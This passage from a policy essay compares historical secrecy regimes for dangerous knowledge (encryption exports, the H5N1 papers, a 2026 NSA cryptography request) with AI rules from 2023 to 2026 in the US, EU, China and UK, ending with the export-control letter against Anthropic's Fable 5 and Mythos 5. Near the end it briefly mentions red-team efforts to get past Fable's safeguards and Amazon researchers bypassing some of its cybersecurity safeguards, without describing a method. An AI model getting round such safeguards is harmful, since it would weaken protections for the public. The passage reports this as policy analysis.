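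For some years the export rules probably did what the NSA wanted. Many companies sold the weak version everywhere because one product was simpler, and foreign users of American browsers had poor protection. But people who wanted strong encryption could get it. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Its developers later found a legal way to export it, because the rules did not cover printed books. They printed the source code and shipped it to Europe, where volunteers scanned thousands of pages back into a computer.

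The government weakened the controls in stages and removed most of them in January 2000. Companies could export ordinary products with encryption keys of any length after a review, and programmers could post source code if they notified the government. Online shops needed strong encryption, the lawsuits by Bernstein and Junger had put the rules in legal doubt, and American firms had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors.

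The export restrictions on encryption were still causing harm 15 years after officials relaxed them. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the old export-grade encryption, and that an attacker could force them to use it. This exposed Americans as well as the foreigners the restrictions were meant to expose.

Encryption software is the closest of these precedents to model weights. Both are files that a computer runs, and both cost almost nothing to copy. But encryption mainly protects its users, and millions of businesses needed it. The failure of controls on encryption therefore doesn't show that controls on a tool for attack would fail too, especially if few honest people needed the tool.

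### The influenza papers

The bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it by 2011, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin set out to learn whether that could change. Each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals that flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

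A US government advisory board feared that someone might use the papers to start a pandemic, or that more laboratories would make such viruses and let one escape. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and the specific mutations. The board could not enforce this, but the journals held the papers back while governments discussed them. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause similar experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

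Under the redaction plan, someone had to decide who would receive the full papers, because health officials in countries with outbreaks might need the list of mutations to recognise a dangerous strain. Nobody found a workable way to share the papers with hundreds of legitimate scientists and keep them from everyone else. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured eventual publication in full. The researchers also revised their papers, and Fouchier explained that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. In March the board reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's.

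Kawaoka's paper came out in May. The Dutch government had also told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his manuscript to an American journal, because doing so counted as exporting sensitive technology under European Union rules. Fouchier argued that his work fell under the rules' exemption for basic scientific research. He first said that he would publish without permission, then applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. *Science* published the paper in June.

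His employer went to court over the principle and lost in 2013, when a Dutch court held that the government had been entitled to demand an export licence for the publication of a scientific paper. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, and the courts never finally decided whether the government could use export law in this way.

Nobody is known to have misused either paper. This is weak evidence that publication was safe, because such catastrophes would be rare anyway, and equally weak evidence for secrecy, which lasted only about six months. Repeating the work would have required virus samples, a well-equipped laboratory and considerable skill. These obstacles are substantial but much easier to overcome than a lack of plutonium, and they shrink as laboratory techniques get cheaper.

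### The cryptography request of 2026

In 2026 the NSA, which in the 1990s had worried about codes that nobody could break, feared that AI would break the codes everyone uses. Publication had seemed uncontroversial only a few months earlier, in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use.

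Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

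The *New York Times* reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it (Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026). Sources told Reuters that Google had also stopped, in November, and that Anthropic had been waiting since October (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. The agency disputed the reports on December 8 (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026). The exact terms of the request remain uncertain because all accounts of it come from anonymous sources.

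On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement did not mention a pause, and it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

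The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and named no affected algorithm. Official warnings on December 2 had been harder to interpret. One from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while one from three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) pointed out. Both could be true, but a bank could not tell from them which systems to fix first.

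So far the control seems to depend on cooperation. Reuters reported that the NSA was considering stricter rules, including security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and an early look by the agency at any significant finding. Reuters could not determine whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. His approval matters legally because a company that agrees to a request has no order to appeal, and the safeguards that courts demand of licensing systems never apply.

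Critics think the effort will fail. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign companies would continue. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) argues that limits on finding flaws could leave Americans more exposed to attack. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

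These objections apply much more to a long ban on research than to a short delay in publishing the details. Security researchers routinely keep a flaw secret while the affected company repairs it. Here the repair is a move to newer encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics and which the companies say don't have these weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic aim to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. But by some estimates cited by Reuters' source, Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones, so a rival might find the same weaknesses before these two companies have finished, and most organisations will take longer. Secrecy also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded and will decrypt later.

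### What decided the outcomes

The legal controls that lasted longest applied where the government could easily find the people involved. Patent applicants come to the government, and bomb programmes need enormous plants. Export rules on encryption worked fairly well on large companies that sold software but badly on individuals who posted it. Voluntary cooperation could begin much faster than legislation, as it did in 1940 and 2026, but a single refusal could end it. Joliot-Curie's team refused to stay silent in 1939, and Gilmore needed only one copy of Merkle's paper to make it public.

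Voluntary restraint was often backed by law. Meyer's letter was unofficial, but it warned researchers about a real statute. Fouchier applied for his licence because he risked prosecution without it. The AI companies may likewise be cooperating partly because they expect to be regulated if they don't.

Scarce materials did more than secrecy to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, so the atomic case is a limited precedent for restricting model weights. A bomb design is useless without fissile material such as plutonium, whereas anyone with suitable computers can run a published model. The precedent is more relevant where causing harm with a model also requires something scarce, such as laboratory equipment for making a biological weapon.

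Secrecy in cryptography lasted only until others made the same discoveries independently, and independent discovery also ended the *Progressive* case. Secrecy gained months or years, and its value depended on whether anyone used the time. The same would apply to an unpublished model. Another developer is unlikely to produce exactly the same weights, but it can train a model with similar abilities, so withholding the first model gives defenders time only until a rival catches up and publishes.

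None of these episodes shows clearly how much secrecy achieved. Nobody can know what would have happened if the graphite paper had been published in 1940, and the government won't reveal what its patent secrecy orders have prevented. Failures are also easier to see than successes, because leaks make news and attacks that never happened don't. That bias may make secrecy look less effective than it was, but supporters of secrecy still can't assume that it was responsible for every year without an attack.

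| Episode | What people feared | Power used | What they held back | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English press licensing | Heresy and rebellion | Law | Books without official approval | About 150 years, with gaps | Parliament refused to renew the act in 1695 |
| Physicists' silence | A German atomic bomb | Cooperation among scientists and journals | Papers on fission | From 1940 | Wartime military secrecy, then law, replaced it |
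| Restricted data | The spread of nuclear weapons | Law | Weapon designs and production methods | Since 1946 | Still in force |
| *The Progressive* | Hydrogen bombs in more countries | Court order under the Atomic Energy Act | One magazine article | About six months in 1979 | A newspaper printed similar information |
| Invention secrecy | Use of new inventions by enemies | Law | Patent applications, with 6,471 orders in force in September 2024 | Up to a year at a time, often renewed | Still in force; agencies rescind a few orders each year |
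| Cryptography research | Ciphers the NSA could not read | Legal warnings and secrecy orders, then voluntary review | Some papers and inventions | Usually months, from 1977 | Publicity, leaks and continued publication |
| Encryption exports | Strong encryption abroad | Law | Software with long keys | Until 2000 for most products | Business pressure, foreign competition and lawsuits |
| H5N1 papers | A pandemic from misuse or an accident | Official advice and cooperation; in the Netherlands, export law | Methods and mutations in two papers | About six months | The advisory board reversed itself and the Dutch granted a licence |
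| AI and cryptography, 2026 | Attacks on encryption in use | A reported request and cooperation; possible rules later | Methods and details of the weaknesses | Since about October 2026 | Continuing in December 2026 |

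## What governments have required of AI developers since 2023

The NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research had no published rule behind it, but most of what governments have asked of AI developers since 2023 is in published laws and orders. These differ from press licensing and the "born secret" rule because they mostly require developers to test their models and report what they find. Some measures can keep a model from the public, but they apply at different points, so it matters which act each one governs and what happens to a developer who goes ahead anyway.

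### Washington, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. Developers only had to report this information, so one with alarming test results could still host or publish the model. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

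Biden's order also told the Commerce Department to study whether publishing model weights needed its own rules. In July 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet. NTIA assessed their *marginal risk*, the risk they add beyond that already posed by other models, tools and published knowledge. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

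Monitoring, as NTIA described it, would require officials to choose an early indicator for each danger, set a threshold and prepare possible responses. Closed models were often the best indicator, because open models tend to gain the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway", and a restriction works best if it takes effect before open models catch up.

Governments now have much less time to respond to a new ability before it appears in a downloadable model. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that by December 2026 the best downloadable model was about three months behind. An agency would struggle to notice a new ability, propose a rule, take public comments and finish the rule in that time. NTIA's advice to wait and keep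 the option open was sensible in 2024, but it depended on the government being able to act quickly. NTIA itself admitted that the government lacked the capacity to respond to many of the risks.

NTIA also described possible restrictions. The strictest would bar all public access to a model, whether through a hosted service or published weights. A milder one would allow hosted access but bar developers from publishing the weights. The government could also order model-sharing websites not to carry restricted weights. NTIA thought export law might authorize some of these measures, though it didn't examine the legal question in detail. It warned that any such rule would depend heavily on other countries adopting similar ones.

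The report was not binding. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration encouraged American companies to publish open models.

### California and New York

State legislators came closer to restricting publication. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It barred developers from making such a model available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

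The ban applied to both publication and hosted launches. Larkfield could have published Heron without asking for permission, but it would first have had to assess the risk and write down its precautions. If California's attorney general thought Larkfield had got this wrong, he could have sued and asked a judge for an injunction. This arrangement is closer to conditional restriction than to approval regulation. The final bill also required developers to be able to shut down the copies of a model they controlled, but not other copies, which eased one of the main worries of open-weight developers.

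Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it selected models by their cost and size, not by whether people used them in high-risk settings, and that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The first objection is essentially the argument for use-based regulation. The second is an argument for selecting models by what they can do, and a bill that did so would not necessarily have been weaker.

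Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but drops the ban. Any developer above the computing threshold must publish a report on a new model by the time it makes the model available. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

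SB 53 uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to someone else to use, modify or copy, so its reporting requirement covers both publishing a model's weights and launching it as a hosted service. The law gives the state no power to stop either kind of release. If Larkfield published an honest report saying that Heron could help someone attack a power grid, and put the weights online the same afternoon, it would have met its duty to report. Larkfield might still face an ordinary lawsuit if an attack followed.

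New York's RAISE Act changed in much the same way before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to SB 53. The amended law applies from January 2027 and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

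Both states considered a rule that could have kept a dangerous model off the internet, but ended up with a duty to disclose instead. Both legislatures passed such rules and the governors objected, so these two cases don't prove that they are politically impossible.

The surviving laws also face pressure from the federal government. In a December 2025 order, Trump told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws and raised the possibility of using federal grants as leverage, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state laws. OpenAI wants one federal standard to replace the state rules, according to 高, while Anthropic opposes overriding them unless Congress passes a law at least as strong.

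### The order of June 2, 2026

The Trump administration first removed federal AI rules but changed course after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier policy of fast innovation without guardrails.

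Trump then backed away from a proposed order on AI safety before signing a different one on June 2 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). In the signed version, he asked for about a month of early access to advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

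The White House order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process in which a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's cyberattack and defence capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

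The 30 days for review come before partners get the model, not before the public does, and the order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last. The classified test covers only cyber skills, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses would not be a covered frontier model under the order.

Section 3(c) of the order disclaims mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interpreted this as ruling out an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But it also pointed out that section 3 creates what a mandatory system would need most, a government test for when a model has become dangerous.

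The disclaimer only prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licence. A later part of the order preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government relied on export law for its order to Anthropic.

### The framework that nobody outside has read

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials showed it to staff from more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. 高 adds that people there were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may not have been completely final. That evening, Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the document.

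Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended or were briefed. Axios reported that it defines a covered frontier model as a *closed-source* model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Several agencies would take part in the review instead of one office.

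The White House's AI vetting plan exempts open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett confirmed this with three people familiar with the policy (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026). According to Axios, the text also states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after developers release them.

The review's scope is odd because it covers hosted models, which the government has already shown it can switch off, but leaves out open models, which nobody can recall once they are released. One practical reason is that a voluntary review depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington, and Chinese developers have little reason to care about that. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".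 Another reason is that American companies had just signed Nvidia's July letter against restrictions on open models.

Those reasons explain why the framework doesn't cover Moonshot, but not why it exempts an American company that plans to publish a frontier model. If the definition was reported correctly, Larkfield could avoid the review of Heron by deciding to publish the weights. Few companies would give away an expensive model just to save 30 days, but a rule meant to reduce risk shouldn't reward that choice. Officials may have seen the problem, since they told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

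In September more than 25 organisations from both the left and the right asked the White House to publish its secret framework for testing AI models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) explains that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the briefings, so the largest companies knew the rules and their competitors did not. According to an August report in Semafor, there was also concern that companies that hadn't seen the framework might decline to join because they knew too little about it. The document was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers.

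### Whether the voluntary review is really a licence

Critics with very different politics have described the American system as de facto licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the same argument in June, citing the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 that followed within weeks of a supposedly voluntary order.

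Two people told CNBC that in July the administration went further and began deciding which companies got early access to new models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases.

The official is right about the law, because a licence is a legal condition and a developer that launched a hosted model without review would break no rule in the June order. But companies also consider what else the government could do to them, and its treatment of Anthropic in June made that threat believable. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted by 高, calls the result a "soft compliance system" in which a company can't realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

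Still, the arrangement is less orderly than a licensing system, which would have an issuing office, published criteria and a way for applicants to challenge a refusal. Here three officials share the lead, the criteria are secret, and the order states that it creates no right enforceable in court. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators complained that companies needed clear rules instead of changing instructions. A developer might reasonably prefer actual licensing, because it could then sue over a refusal.

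Whatever its name, the system governs hosted launches. Nothing reported about it would require Larkfield to get permission before publishing Heron's weights.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to models as well as to the products built on them. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These rules cover the model whether the company sells access to it or offers it as a free download.

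Open models get a partial exemption. If a developer publishes the weights, the model's architecture and instructions for use under a free licence, it doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for businesses. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The Commission interprets "free" strictly in its guidance. A licence doesn't count if it restricts use once a company has a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licence does at 700 million.

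The EU AI Act requires less paperwork for open models, except for the most capable ones, which are treated as posing *systemic risk*, meaning risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. The American framework, by contrast, exempts open models at the frontier.

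Larkfield still wouldn't need the Commission's approval to publish Heron. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, developers judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they release a model, and send the Commission a report. As Özcan and colleagues describe, the code's drafters knew that open-weight developers can't monitor users, so they emphasised safeguards before release and clear warnings to people who build on the model. Mistral, the best-known European publisher of open weights, signed the code, but Meta refused to.

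Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model after its release. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hosted model, such an order could take effect as quickly as the American order against Anthropic. If Heron's weights were public, a recall would affect only Larkfield's own download page and its business in Europe, not the copies others had already downloaded.

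Other parts of the Act regulate finished systems. The duties on "high-risk" products, such as software for screening job applicants, do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, as the European Commission announced that month. It can keep a product off the market, but it applies only to AI systems, and the Act's preamble explains that a model isn't a system until someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The ban therefore clearly covers the maker of a nudification app, but probably not someone who posts only the weights of an image model that can be used for the same purpose,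 unless a court decides that weights packaged for easy use are effectively an app.

### China

China has the clearest requirement to get official clearance before an AI service opens to the public. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Regulators examine each filing, and companies wait for them to accept it. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie to the general public only at the end of August 2023, after getting clearance. By the end of March 2025, regulators had accepted filings for 346 services.

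A technical standard from 2024 describes what officials look for. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from incitement against the state to discrimination and copyright infringement. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. To guard against excessive caution, it needs a second set of at least 500 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. Özcan and colleagues point out that the Measures focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on the dangers of very capable models.

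These rules require approval for hosted launches and deployment, and censorship is one of their purposes. The Measures don't require permission before posting weights, and they exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. Under these rules, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have become some of the most important publishers of open models.

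The filing system still affects the weights that foreigners download. Companies that train a model to pass the Chinese test often publish it with the same refusals, and users elsewhere have to train those out, as people did with Qwen 2's answers about Taiwan. Under the 2024 standard, companies building a service on someone else's model were also supposed to use one that had already been filed. A Chinese hospital chatbot built on Heron could have broken that rule even though Larkfield had published the weights legally in another country.

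The Chinese government licenses public AI services but doesn't require a license to publish a model, which suggests that a government willing to censor AI won't necessarily restrict its publication. It probably allows publication because open models help Chinese companies win users abroad and because it already controls what public services inside the country may offer. A democracy couldn't rely on the second reason without building a similar system of control.

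### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has relied mainly on voluntary testing. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, evaluates advanced models before and after launch but can't block their release. The government introduced no AI bill in 2025, although Özcan and colleagues had expected one that would borrow from the EU's AI Act.

The strictest British measure is a criminal offence that the government put in the Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025. It covers making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an image generator designed to make child sexual abuse images, with a prison sentence of up to five years. The definition of an image generator includes programs and "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to cover a model's weights.

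Whether the law covers a model then depends on the words "made or adapted". If someone downloads a general image model and retrains it on abuse images, the new weights are adapted for creating such images, so posting them or even keeping them on a private computer would be a crime. The original developer would be in a different position because it made the model for ordinary pictures, even if it knew that a few users would misuse it.

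This is a full restriction on publication, since it makes sharing certain weights illegal. It avoids most of the difficulties that a ban on Heron would face because the forbidden weights have essentially one purpose, so hospitals and novelists lose nothing. It shows that a democratic government will outlaw weights in an extreme case, but it offers little guidance on a general-purpose model with one dangerous ability among thousands of useful ones.

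### Bans that people have sought

Some people want governments to stop advanced AI systems from being developed, which would in effect also prevent their release. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as *Reason* reported that November. It hasn't become law. On November 12 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to *Claims Journal*, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity. This is an ambitious use of general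 business law, and the suit had produced no order halting development by early December.

### How many measures require permission to publish

The table leaves out export controls, such as the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and the June 2026 order to Anthropic, because they follow a different logic. It includes the vetoed California bill because, of the American measures, it came closest to restricting publication.

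| Measure | Status | What it governs | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting order, US | In force from October 2023; revoked January 2025 | Training and testing | No |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed September 2024 | Training, publication and hosted launch | It could have, if the risk was unreasonable |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Reports on publication and hosted launch | No |
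| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Applies from January 2027 | Reports on publication and hosted launch | No |
| June 2026 order and August framework, US | Voluntary; framework unpublished as of October 13, 2026 | Hosted launch; open models reportedly exempt | Not by law, though companies may feel unable to refuse |
| General-purpose model rules, EU | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Publication and hosted launch | Yes, but mainly by restriction or recall afterwards |
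| High-risk system rules, EU | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Deployment and use | They can keep a product off the market, but not a model |
| Ban on nudification apps and AI abuse images, EU | Applies since December 2, 2026 | Deployment and use | It can stop an app; weights alone are probably outside it |
| Interim Measures, China | In force since August 2023 | Hosted launch and deployment to the Chinese public | Yes, for public services; not for posting weights |
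| Offence for tools made to create child abuse images, UK | Introduced in a bill in February 2025 | Making, possession, publication and use of such tools | Yes, for weights made or adapted for that purpose |

Of these ten measures, none requires a developer to get permission before publishing model weights.

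## Export controls on AI models, 2025 and 2026

Export law requires a company to get a government licence before it sends controlled goods, software or technology to a foreigner, and the company can face criminal penalties if it goes ahead without one. The US government has tried twice to apply this law to AI models. In January 2025 it issued a general rule about model weights, which it abandoned before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it sent a letter to one company, Anthropic, and within hours the company took two of the world's most capable models offline for everybody.

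### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under rules called the Export Administration Regulations. They cover physical goods, software and *technology*, which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The blueprint for a controlled machine tool counts as technology, and so does an engineer's explanation of it.

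The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include both sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a *deemed export*, because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country. If a German engineer in Ohio studies controlled blueprints, her employer may need the same licence it would need to send them to Germany. Releasing object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, doesn't count as a deemed export. The deemed export rule also doesn't apply to permanent residents or to certain protected people, such as refugees.

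A *release* happens when a foreign person learns the technology. Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.15, that can happen through a conversation, a document, or inspecting an item in a way that "reveals" the technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly doesn't necessarily reveal anything, and that potential access alone isn't a release.

Section 734.7 of the regulations generally excludes published technology and software from export control, meaning anything that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Posting it on a public website is enough. Older Commerce guidance applied the exclusion even when the export itself first made the technology public, as when a paper was sent to a foreign journal. Besides the duty to notify the government about some encryption code, there is an exception for files that are ready to print a gun, which since 2020 have stayed under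 control even if they are online. Commerce can add more exceptions without Congress because the exclusion is a regulation.

Most export rules apply to everyone who trades in an item, and the government publishes them. BIS can also privately tell a single company, in an *"is informed" letter*, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect without a draft rule or public comments. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often as a first step towards a public rule. Nvidia received one in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

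### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips country by country and put model weights on the control list for the first time. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and a group of allied countries.

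The rule did not restrict published weights. Commerce reasoned that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones, and that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since requiring a licence would not keep that level of ability from anyone. The controls would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time someone published the weights of a more capable model.

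Suppose Larkfield had trained its invented model, Heron, above the threshold. It would have needed a licence to send the weights privately to one hospital in Brazil, but not to publish them for anyone in the world to use. This difference fits the rule's purpose, though it looks absurd, because the rule was meant to stop rivals from obtaining models that their developers wanted to keep secret. The rule relied on developers having commercial reasons not to publish their best work, and it did not stop a company from publishing a frontier model anyway. Commerce's two reasons also depended on conditions in January 2025, and a later administration could have decided that those reasons no longer held.

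On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Officials who wanted to control an AI model in June 2026 therefore had no enforced rule on model weights.

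### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They were the same model with different levels of safeguards, as were the later 5.2 versions. Only a few partners working on cyber defence got Mythos 5. Before the launch, Anthropic, outside testers and the American and British governments had together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

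The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived that Friday. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to a foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter didn't explicitly order a shutdown, because Anthropic could apply for licences. But the company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer, and couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it turned both models off for all customers. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

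The government didn't publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16. Two days later, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about it. They asked what standard he had applied, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

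On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but kept the export controls on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and the next day Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide.

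The June 30 letter cites three commitments by Anthropic, as summarised in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026): to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, written by lawyers who represented a customer suing over the order, objects that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal. Their client had an obvious interest in that complaint, but it is fair, because Anthropic got its models back without learning what would cause it to lose them again.

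### What each side says about the danger

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computers, found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, but they disagree about how much this mattered.

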